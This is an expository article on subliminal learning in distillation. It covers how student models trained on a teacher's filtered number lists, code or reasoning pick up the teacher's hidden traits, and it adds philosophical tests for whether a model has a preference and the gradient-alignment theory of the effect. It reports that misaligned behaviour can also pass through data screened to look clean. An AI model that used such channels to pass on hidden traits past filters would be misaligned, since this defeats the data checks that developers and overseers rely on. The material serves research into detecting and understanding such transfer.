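# Telling acquired dispositions from surface imitation in distillation experiments

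## How distillation experiments work

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small model that behaves much like a large one but costs less to run. The classic method comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which a small model learns to match the predictions of a "cumbersome" one.

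A student model is normally expected to learn what its training data show, so one trained on a teacher's maths solutions should get better at maths. But in July 2025, *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues) reported that a student trained only on lists of numbers from an owl-loving teacher became fond of owls, at least in its answers. The paper named this effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Other groups have since repeated and altered the experiment many times, and they disagree about what the student acquires. It may have acquired a preference that would show up in new situations, or it may only have matched some statistics of the teacher's outputs that also lead it to produce the word "owl".

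Throughout this work, "reference model" means the student before its training in the experiment, and "trait" means whatever the experimenters put into the teacher and then look for in the student.

### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model predicts the next token of a text. Tokens are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given the text so far (the prefix), the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Software then draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same model generates both answers about animals and lists of random numbers this way, so training it on one can affect the other.

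A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss measures how badly the model's predictions fit the training data, and each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning repeats this process on a small dataset, starting from a model already pretrained on a vast amount of text.

Activations, unlike weights, are the numbers a model computes as it processes a particular text to make a prediction. In the usual architecture, every token position has a long vector, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model produces different activations on the same text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by running the student and the reference model on the same prompts and averaging the gap between their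 residual streams. Researchers can also push a model's behaviour in some direction by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its activations while it runs.

Most of the students in this literature have had a restricted kind of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to save memory. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns a correction to it:

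$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number the experimenter picks. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ builds the change in the output from those numbers alone. So at rank 1 the correction can respond to only one direction in the input and change the output along only one direction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and a rank-8 adapter adjusts 65,536. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the student is initially identical to the reference model.

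### Three kinds of distillation

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the text that follows it, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in $y$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens in $y$ before it. The teacher's probabilities are $p_T$ and the student's are $p_S$.

In hard-label distillation the teacher writes text and the student trains on it as if a person had written it. The loss, which Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, write out for the number experiments (averaging over tokens where the formula here sums), is the negative log-likelihood:

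$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\Big[\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The loss at each position depends on the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote, and it rises as that probability falls. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred.

Soft-label distillation keeps the text but replaces the single token by the teacher's whole set of probabilities over the vocabulary $V$:

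$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_t \sum_{v \in V} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The text $y$ can come from the teacher or from an existing collection. As Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out, minimising this loss is the same as minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ that divergence is

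$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

which is zero when the two agree and grows as $Q$ neglects tokens that $P$ favours.

Suppose that after some prefix the teacher gives 40% to "362", 35% to "144" and 25% to "711". A hard-label student gets one of these numbers, drawn at random, while a soft-label student gets all three percentages. The two losses are equivalent when averaged over enough teacher samples, as *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes, but they can differ greatly with a finite dataset. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained students on the teacher's word lists and its answers to ordinary instructions, with digits and task-related words filtered out. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities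 for its 32 most likely tokens explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs. One that learned from the sampled tokens explained none of it, though it did learn the correct answer format of four integers.

Soft labels include the teacher's probabilities for words that never appear in the text, such as "owl" in an owl experiment. Filtering the text therefore does not remove these words from the training signal. To address this, Dubiński and colleagues also deleted forbidden tokens from the 32 tokens and rescaled the remaining probabilities.

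On-policy distillation changes who writes. The student produces the text and the teacher scores it, position by position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

In on-policy distillation, the student generates text, and training reduces the gap between its next-token probabilities and the teacher's at every step of that text. This method is used because a student trained only on the teacher's text gets no guidance once it has made a mistake the teacher would not make. Thinking Machines compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of your own moves.

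The KL divergence here is taken from student to teacher, and this "reverse" form weighs errors differently. Suppose the teacher gives a word 1% probability, the student gives it 0.01%, and the two agree on the relative odds of all other words. The forward divergence is about 0.036 and the reverse about 0.009, so the forward form penalises this underestimate about four times as much. Reverse KL gives a larger penalty when the student puts probability where the teacher puts almost none. It is the common choice for on-policy training, but some experiments use the forward form on student-written text.

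*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes a distillation experiment that tests for hidden traits. The student, a copy of the small research model Pythia-160M, receives the first 64 tokens of a document from a public text collection and continues it. The teacher has previously trained on synthetic documents that present a particular animal, such as the bear, as the one people love most. During the student's training, the teacher only supplies probabilities for the student's continuations, from which the experimenters have screened out the animal and words associated with it. The preference still passes to the student, and in fewer training steps than with hard labels.

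### The number-sequence experiment

Cloud and colleagues used hard labels in their original experiment. They ran the main version on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and some repeats on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for GPT-4.1, so replications use only open-weight models. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría reused the original code with few changes in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), and their settings illustrate the procedure well.

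**The teacher.** The experimenters take the reference model and give it a system prompt, an instruction that sits ahead of the conversation. It begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time," then names owls as the model's favourite animal and asks it to imbue its answers with that love. No weights change at this stage. (Cloud and colleagues also made some teachers by fine-tuning.)

**The data.** The teacher then gets prompts that have nothing to do with owls. In a typical prompt from the replication in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026), the user lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more values of at most three digits each, with only the numbers returned, separated by commas. The owl teacher's reply starts 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. Varying the wording and the starting numbers gives around 640,000 such prompts, according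 to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026).

A simple filter program discards every reply that breaks the required format. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, kept only replies made up of positive integers below 1,000, with the same separator throughout. This rule removes any reply that contains words, including any that mentions an owl. Van der Weijden and colleagues generated 30,000 replies per teacher, filtered them and kept 10,000, so that every student trained on the same amount. Cloud and colleagues also searched their data for remaining hints of the traits, using other language models as classifiers and reading many examples themselves, and found nothing reliable.

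The student is a fresh copy of the reference model, trained on the surviving prompts and replies without the owl prompt. The loss counts only the reply, so the student learns to continue lists as the teacher did. Cloud and colleagues trained their open-weight students with LoRA at rank 8. How OpenAI's service trained students is unknown because the company does not publish its fine-tuning procedure.

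The **control student** is a second copy of the reference model that gets the same training, but on numbers the reference model generated without the owl prompt. Any change that comes just from training on thousands of number lists should appear in the control student too.

Both student models then answer 50 differently worded questions about their favourite animal, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word." They answer each question many times because their answers are sampled at random. Each student's score is the share of its answers that name the owl.

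Cloud and colleagues compared the student with the reference model before any training and with the control student. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports that the trained student chose owls more than 60% of the time and the control student 12%. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the journal version, gives the same two figures for the teacher's favourite animal or tree in general. Transfer, measured as the student's rise over its matched control, was therefore at least 48 percentage points.

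That is a large effect, and open-weight models show it less reliably. For the wolf, Nief and colleagues measured a rate of 8.9% in the original Qwen2.5-7B and 20.8% in a rank-8 student. Cloud and colleagues found transfer in Qwen2.5-7B for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix). Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same model and confirmed the general result, but for the elephant, the dog and the tiger, the student named the animal less often than the control student did. They also tested Ministral 8B, which showed almost no effect for any trait.

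A carrier, as the term is used here, is the seemingly unrelated data through which the trait passes. Besides numbers, Cloud and colleagues transferred traits through computer code and written-out reasoning on maths problems. They also report that misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful answers of a kind the reference model does not give, can pass this way.

The choice of models mattered more than the carrier. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher raised the preference in a GPT-4.1 nano student but not in a Qwen2.5 student. The effect was also absent in most pairs of different GPT models. The exception was GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved state of one earlier model. They take this pattern as evidence that the numbers contain something specific to the model that generated them, and support this with a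 theorem about students and teachers that start from the same weights.

Some transfer now appears possible even when teacher and student don't share a base model. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students across pairs of small models and found some transfer, mostly tiny, even where teacher and student had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data. Among students that beat every control, the median gain was 0.8 percentage points in such pairs, compared with 35.3 when teacher and student were the same model.

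It is well established that, for at least some models, a student trained on the right numbers answers "owl" far more often than a control student does. But a higher rate of one word, in reply to one kind of question, does not by itself show what the student has acquired. To call it a preference, we would need to see the student do something beyond saying "owl".

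## What it means to say that a student has acquired a preference or a goal

Researchers use "preference" to mean quite different things. Hadley and Gultepe define a model's preference for an animal as the share of its answers to the preference questions that contain that animal. By that definition, a student that says "owl" more often prefers owls more, and no further evidence is needed. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, mean a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and they had each of 20 models carry out the tasks it picked. A student could easily have the first kind of preference without the second.

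### Four hypotheses about a student that says "owl"

The simplest possibility is a word bias: training has raised the probability of "owl" whatever the question. Suppose training adds a constant $b$ to the logit of "owl" at every position. If $p$ was the word's old probability and $p'$ is its new one, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{b}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so the odds of "owl" rise by the same factor everywhere. Going from 12% to 60%, roughly the gap between the control student and the owl student in the original GPT-4.1 experiment, takes a factor of 11, or $b \approx 2.4$. The same bias would lift "owl" from 1% to 10% as an answer to "What is your least favourite animal?", which is hardly what an owl lover would say. In the middle of a recipe, where the word might have had a probability of one in a million, it would now have eleven in a million, and nobody would notice. A word bias can therefore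 be strong and still be almost invisible outside questions about animals.

The student may instead have learned an answer tied to one kind of question. It says "owl" when a user asks for its favourite animal, and nothing else about it has changed. Ordinary language models also appear to have different preferences in different tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared what models choose in standard one-shot preference tasks with how they play strategic games. The models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff and about the environment in the one-shot tasks than in the games.

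A general shift is a constant push towards a concept or persona that the reference model already represents. Blank and colleagues tested this idea on 16 animals. For each animal, they extracted a steering vector from the teacher, added it to the reference model, and measured how often the model then named the animal. Students learned most of the animals that steering could bring out. Steering had no effect for four animals, and no student learned those. The peacock looked like an exception after two passes through the data, but a student learned it after ten. This suggests that training on the numbers mostly strengthens something the model could already do.

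Training can push a student towards *owls* or towards the persona of *someone who loves owls*. When asked for its least favourite animal, a student pushed towards owls is more likely to name them, while one pushed towards the persona is less likely to. For a trait such as readiness to cheat, only the persona version makes much sense.

Finally, the student may have acquired a disposition that guides its relevant choices. It favours owls when a choice involves them, however the prompt is worded, and otherwise behaves as before. Wang and colleagues found a pattern like this for tedious work. Their models chose between a short and a long version of the same task and then had to do the one they chose. At equal output length, the models usually picked the short version more often when the task was dull, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. The two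 options appeared in random order, so a habit of picking the first one can't explain the difference.

A real student might fit several of these descriptions at once.

### What a goal adds

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), quote a definition of desire from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Roughly, someone who desires an outcome tends to do whatever would help produce it if their beliefs were correct. By this definition, a student that has acquired a goal should change its actions when its information about its situation changes, but keep working towards the same outcome.

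Suppose the student has to give money to one of two charities. One is called Owl Friends, but the prompt explains that it cuts down the old trees where owls nest. The other, Meadow Trust, puts up nest boxes. A student with the goal of helping owls gives to Meadow Trust. If the prompt adds that Meadow Trust no longer takes money but needs people to write letters, this student offers to write them. A student that only favors whatever mentions owls gives to Owl Friends.

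Models can have very consistent preferences that don't work as goals in this sense. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, including lives saved for different animal species. A ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted its other choices with 94% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which the winning entry would earn funding for some outcome. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked high beat entries written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work when prompted to, and simply telling them to try hard gave a win rate of 76.8%.

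That doesn't settle the matter for every kind of effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a multi-step task leading to a donation depended on the recipient. Persistence may be easier to shift than quality. Either way, a student could choose owls in every pairwise question without working any harder for them.

### What each hypothesis predicts

In the table, a trigger is a cue in the prompt that switches on the teacher's trait. All comparisons are with a control student.

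| Test | Word bias | Answer tied to one kind of question | General shift | Disposition that guides choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed question ("least favourite") | "Owl" more often | No change, unless the wording is close enough to set off the learned answer | "Owl" more often if the push is towards owls, less often if towards an owl lover | "Owl" less often |
| Unrelated prompt | "Owl" slightly more often where an animal's name would fit | No change | Owls, or the persona's other habits, turn up unasked | No change unless the prompt offers a choice that affects owls |
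| Costly choice | An effect only if choosing means writing "owl" | No change | A lean towards options that mention owls, even harmful ones; a persona shift looks like a disposition | Gives something up for owls, less often as the price rises |
| Trigger present or absent | Same either way | Only the familiar question matters | Same either way | Appears with the trigger and not without it, if the teacher's trait was conditional |
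| Further training on other data | Fades as the word's probability returns to normal | Survives unless the new data include such questions | Weakens on all prompts together | May stop showing in the situations trained on and remain in others |

The reversed question, which asks for the student's least favourite animal, is not very informative if the student can name any animal. If the control student names the owl 1% of the time, a real preference for owls can only lower that rate to zero, and detecting the drop would take a great many samples. It is better to ask which of two animals the student likes less, because the control can pick the owl about 50% of the time, which leaves room for the rate to rise or fall.

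The predictions about further training are the least firm, because how fast a change fades also depends on the learning rate, the amount of new data and the initial size of the change, none of which the hypotheses specify.

### Masks and mimics

Philosophers have worked out the difficulties with dispositions mostly on glasses and wires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) begins with the simple conditional analysis:

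$$x \text{ is disposed to } M \text{ when } C \iff x \text{ would } M \text{ if } C \text{ were the case}$$

A glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Likewise, a student is disposed to favour owls in a choice if and only if it would favour them if someone offered it the choice.

This rule has counterexamples in both directions. A fragile glass inside good packing material wouldn't break if struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. The packing is a *mask*, which keeps a disposition from showing. David Lewis imagined the opposite case, a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam lives within earshot and tears up any dish that makes the sound. This dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. The Hater is a *mimic*, which produces the behaviour in an object that lacks the disposition.

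Mimics are the main worry in distillation experiments because the standard test checks for a preference in only one way. The experimenters ask the model for its favourite animal and count how often it says owl, and a word bias of 2.4 gives the right count without any tendency to favour owls elsewhere. In Lewis's styrofoam case, a Hater breaks the dish whenever it is struck. Lewis's answer was that a fragile thing must break through a direct and standard process, one that doesn't involve a Hater. That seems right for dishes, but there is no agreed account of what the standard process for having a favourite animal would be in a language model. Applying his answer would therefore require deciding which processes inside the model count as standard.

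Lewis also held that dispositions are intrinsic, so two exact duplicates must share them. A teacher made with a system prompt has the same weights as the reference model, so its preference can't be a disposition of the weights alone. The student answers without the prompt, so whatever makes it say "owl" must be in its own weights. In this respect, the student is a better candidate for having the disposition than the teacher.

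Masks make null results hard to interpret. Suppose a student shows no interest in owls in a task about park budgets. It may have no preference for owls beyond the favourite-animal question, or it may have a broader preference that is masked, for example by earlier training to stay neutral or by a strict output format. An experimenter can name the suspected mask in advance, remove it (by allowing a free-form answer, say) and run the task again on both students. If owls still don't appear, that mask doesn't explain the null result. Without such a test, someone who believes in the hidden preference could explain away any number of null results.

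Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reject the usual reading of these cases, on which the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They hold that it is instead disposed to break when struck without packing. Experimenters lose nothing by adopting this wording, which only adds the conditions to the claim, as in "disposed to pick owls when free to answer at length". David Manley and Ryan Wasserman raise another difficulty, which is that a yes-or-no conditional cannot express one thing being *more* disposed to break than another. This matters for students that sample their answers, because a control student provides a comparison of degree.

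### Standards for ascribing preferences

Even if the student favours owls in most of the tests, whether it has a preference depends partly on what preferences are, and philosophers disagree about that.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, argues that to have an attitude is mainly to match, well enough, the pattern of actions and reactions that people regard as typical of it. He imagines aliens from Beta Hydri who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, plan how to get more of it and feel pleased when they do. People would naturally say that these aliens value molybdenum over gold, without knowing anything about their biology. He also imagines Andi, who has whatever brain state some theory equates with believing that giraffes are born six feet tall, but who would guess three feet and be surprised to hear otherwise. It would be strange to insist that Andi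 believes giraffes are born six feet tall.

The best argument for this standard is practical. People care what others want because of what those others will do and feel. Similarly, a developer who worries that a student might cheat mostly wants to know when it will cheat.

Schwitzgebel's typical pattern includes conscious experience, which a language model may lack. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* therefore introduces "belief*", which leaves experience out. A model has a belief* if it states the claim when asked, relies on it where relevant, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious inferences from it and generally keeps to it unless new evidence comes up. A "preference*" could have much the same conditions. Schwitzgebel found that ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes eggs to waffles, and sometimes wouldn't say, and concluded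 that it probably had no belief* about this. ChatGPT 4.5 is an older model, but the question closely resembles the one about favourite animals.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance leads to similar tests. Someone who takes this stance predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with whatever beliefs and desires fit what it does. In Dennett's view, if these predictions work well across many situations, the system has those beliefs and desires.

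For Schwitzgebel and Dennett, the decisive experiment would be a large and varied set of choices in which the student favours owls and the control student doesn't, including some reversed choices and some where favouring owls means giving something up. Researchers wouldn't need to examine the student's internals, and even if a single steering vector produced all of these choices, the student would still have the preference. On this view, a shift towards an owl-loving persona is one way for a student to acquire a disposition, rather than an alternative to having one.

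The strongest objection is that models' choices may be too unstable to interpret this way. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare countries on questions such as which has "better vibes", either directly or while writing a news article, school essay, Reddit post or video script. Changing the writing task significantly changed the models' choices in 37% of 300 comparisons. In a second experiment, the rates at which models traded one outcome against another shifted by a median factor of 2.47, though the broad order of outcomes stayed the same.

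Goldstein and Levinstein suggest in reply that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own desires, or that one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied answers. The idea of separate agents doesn't help much here, since the claim about a distilled student is that training changed it *across* conversations. Tests can also mislead because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A test scenario full of owls might create the preference it is supposed to detect, so the control student has to face the same scenario.

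Representationalists hold that a preference requires more than behaviour: it requires an inner state with the right content that plays the right part in causing the behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, recall Ned Block's imagined machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table. It could pass any test its table covered, but few people would say it wants anything. The inner cause also matters in practice, because experimenters can test only a small sample of situations, and knowing what caused the choices in those situations is a better guide to choices in others than the observed choices alone.

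Millière and Buckner set out two conditions for calling an internal state a representation. It must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information, so that altering the state alters the behaviour in an intelligible way. They also describe the stricter conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose for beliefs in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use. Accuracy has no obvious counterpart for a preference, but the other three apply fairly well.

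In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) give an example of evidence that a model has preferences. They looked for a state that represents things as good or bad for the model's purposes, rather than merely describing them, as a mind might represent an ice cream as good rather than as cold. In the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B, they found a direction in the activations that predicted how the model ranked tasks that weren't used to fit the direction (a correlation of 0.87). Harmful tasks normally scored lower than harmless ones along this direction, but the order reversed when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. Adding the direction's vector to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's, or the reverse, shifted how often the model chose the first task between about 1% and 99%. A random vector had no effect.

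A representationalist would accept a similar result in a distilled student as decisive if researchers found a state that rates owls highly, that the control student lacks, and whose removal eliminates the owl choices in both new and familiar situations. A direction that represents owls without rating them highly would not be enough. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists have the easier task with language models, since researchers can inspect every activation, but they add that a state that guides behaviour in one prompt and not the next may not count as a desire either.

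Millière and Buckner describe a common sceptical view that ascribing beliefs or desires to language models is a category error that comes from treating them as human. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, a model's output "My favourite animal is the owl" has no literal meaning and therefore doesn't report a preference. Sceptics can add that these models learned from text by millions of people with conflicting tastes, so there is little reason to expect a model to have one set of tastes of its own.

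Millière and Buckner warn against reaching this conclusion through what they call the redescription fallacy, which is to argue that because a model learned by predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. How a system was trained doesn't settle what it can do. But no result with a distilled student would be decisive for a sceptic who thinks preferences need a kind of intention that no language model could have. Even then, the four hypotheses remain useful for predicting what the student will output in untested situations. A sceptic's argument from instability is easier to test. It would be weaker if the student favoured owls whether it was writing a news article, a school essay or a video script, and strong if the effect appeared only when someone asked for its favourite animal.

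## When fitting a teacher's outputs also changes the rest of a student's behaviour

Training on numbers can change a student's answers about animals because the same weights produce both. Sharing weights doesn't explain why the answers should move towards the teacher's instead of changing at random. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this, and much of the later disagreement is over how far the theorem's assumptions hold in real language models.

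### A first step towards the teacher

Call the reference model's weights $\theta_0$. The teacher's weights are $\theta_0 + \Delta_T$, where $\Delta_T$ is the change that gave it the trait, and the student starts at $\theta_0$. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the outputs of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. The matrix $J(x)$ has one row for each weight and one column for each output, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight changes, measured at $\theta_0$. For a small weight change $\Delta$,

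$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)^\top \Delta$$

The student trains to match the teacher's outputs on the carrier inputs. With a squared loss, training lowers

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x \big\| f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta_0+\Delta_T) \big\|^2$$

At the start, the student's error on $x$ is about $-J(x)^\top \Delta_T$, because $\Delta_T$ is the only difference between the two models. The gradient of the loss is $J(x)$ times that error, averaged over inputs. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the student's weights by

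$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)J(x)^\top\big]\,\Delta_T$$

and the inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

$$\Delta_T^\top \Delta_S \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x \big\| J(x)^\top \Delta_T \big\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change. This holds for any carrier inputs. They affect only the size of the inner product, which is zero when the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the outputs for any of them. The KL losses used for language models give the same result near the start, because the extra matrix they put between $J$ and $J^\top$ can't make the product negative.

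Moving towards the teacher doesn't always mean moving towards the trait, but it does if the teacher's change came from one small gradient step on a trait loss, such as its error on the favourite-animal question. $\Delta_T$ then points down the slope of that loss, so a small student step with a positive inner product with $\Delta_T$ lowers the loss too. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result by following the student's answers instead of its weights. In the paper's simplest case, the teacher takes one step on one example, the student takes one step to match some unrelated outputs, and the student's answer to the teacher's example can't move the wrong way.

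### An example with two weights

The approximations above are exact for the model $f(x;\theta) = x_1\theta_1 + x_2\theta_2$, which has two weights and one output, because $J(x) = x$. Suppose the reference model has weights $(0,0)$, the teacher's change is $(1,1)$, and the input $(1,1)$ represents the question that reveals the trait. On that input, the teacher outputs 2 and the untrained student outputs 0.

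Let the carrier input be $(1,0)$. The teacher outputs 1 and the student 0, so the student's first step is

$$\Delta_S = \eta \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \eta \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The student's answer to the trait question has gone from 0 to $\eta$, though no training example contained that question. Training continues until the weights reach $(1,0)$. The student then matches the teacher perfectly on the carrier and answers 1 to the trait question, half the teacher's answer of 2. More training on the same carrier won't change the student's answer, because there is no error left to correct.

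With the carrier input $(1,-1)$, the teacher outputs $1 - 1 = 0$. The student already outputs 0, so the loss is zero from the start and the student fits the teacher perfectly without acquiring any of the trait.

Suppose a different student encodes the trait question as $(-1,1)$. It trains on the carrier $(1,0)$, moves to $(1,0)$ as before, and answers $-1$, which is further from the teacher's answer than its starting answer was. Copying the teacher's weights wouldn't have helped either, since this student would then answer $-1 + 1 = 0$. The theorem needs a shared start because the effect of a weight change depends on the rest of the model.

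Even when the student and teacher start from the same weights, training on the teacher's outputs can move the student's output on another input away from the teacher's. On the input $(-1,2)$, the teacher outputs 1, but the student with weights $(1,0)$ outputs $-1$. The theorem concerns the teacher's change as a whole, while the output on this input depends on a part of that change that the carrier misrepresents. If the teacher had been trained with a single gradient step on $(-1,2)$, its change would have been parallel to $(-1,2)$, and the student's output could not have moved the wrong way. Real teachers are trained with many steps on many examples, so no single trait is guaranteed to move toward the teacher's.

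### How much of the change the carrier reveals

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, turn the half-transferred answer in the example into a general measure. They estimate the smallest weight change that would reproduce the teacher's new outputs on the carrier, call it $\Delta_{\text{pub}}$, and compare it with the teacher's full change along the direction $g$ that matters for the trait:

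$$\chi = \frac{g^\top \Delta_{\text{pub}}}{g^\top \Delta_T}$$

With the carrier $(1,0)$ and the trait direction $(1,1)$, $\chi$ is one half. With the carrier $(1,-1)$ it is zero.

The test used small image classifiers that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Each teacher was then trained further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started as a copy of the classifier from before that extra training and learned only to match the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. In convolutional networks, $\chi$ was about zero and the student did not learn the swap. In a narrow fully connected network, $\chi$ was about 0.11 and the student made the swap 41% as often as the teacher. In a simulated quantum network, the figures were 0.73 and 95%. $\chi$ ranked the networks correctly but badly underestimated the transfer in the fully connected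 one. All of these students shared their teacher's starting point, so a shared start does not guarantee transfer when the carrier is narrow.

Li and colleagues argue that random inputs make good carriers because they probe many directions in the weights at once. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a hidden preference for cats and varied what it wrote about. Students trained on its random numbers named the cat 90.8% of the time, compared with 63.1% for random gibberish, 34.3% for answers to medical questions, and 3.2% without the bias. This fits their account, but the carriers also differ in other ways. A medical question constrains the answer much more tightly than a request for random numbers, so the teacher's preference has less room to affect the text.

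### What the theorem leaves out

The most obvious gap is that the theorem, read literally, does not apply to the usual owl teacher. That teacher is the reference model with a system prompt, so its weights are unchanged. The theorem may still apply indirectly if the prompt acts roughly like a fixed vector added to the activations, since a small change to some of the model's weights could have had the same effect.

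The theorem also covers only one step, while students take hundreds. After the first step, the student has new weights and a different $J$, so its later steps may not point towards the teacher. Li and colleagues split a later step into three parts. One always pushes the student's answer in the right direction, one comes from the drift in $J$, and one comes from the teacher's other training examples. They assume, without proof, that the second and third average out to zero over many steps.

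Zhang and Chen found that this transfer can fail. They varied the teacher's learning rate, which changed how far the teacher moved from the starting point it shared with the student. The student's performance first rose with this distance, because a teacher that has moved further gives a clearer signal, and then fell when the teacher had moved too far for the linear approximation to hold. At that distance, many different weight changes can reproduce the teacher's outputs, and the student may learn one that doesn't produce the trait.

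Finally, a number-list student is trained on sampled tokens, which match the teacher's probabilities only on average, and a good deal of noise remains with 10,000 lists. The filter adds further distortion by discarding some replies.

### Taking the trait out of the gradient

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines what happens after the first step. It uses a toy version of subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues devised for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher learns to classify digits with the ten. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to match only the teacher's three spare outputs, using only images of random noise, so it never sees a digit or a label.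 Over 100 runs, it still classified an average of 55% of test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

At each step, the gradient of the student's own loss, $g_{\text{distill}}$, was compared with the gradient it would have had if it had been learning digits, $g_{\text{trait}}$. The cosine between them was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The student seems to learn digits because this slight alignment persists for most of training.

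To test whether that push was really the cause, they removed it. Whenever the two gradients had a positive inner product, they subtracted the part of the student's gradient that lay along the trait gradient:

$$\tilde g = g_{\text{distill}} - \frac{g_{\text{distill}}^\top g_{\text{trait}}}{\|g_{\text{trait}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{trait}}$$

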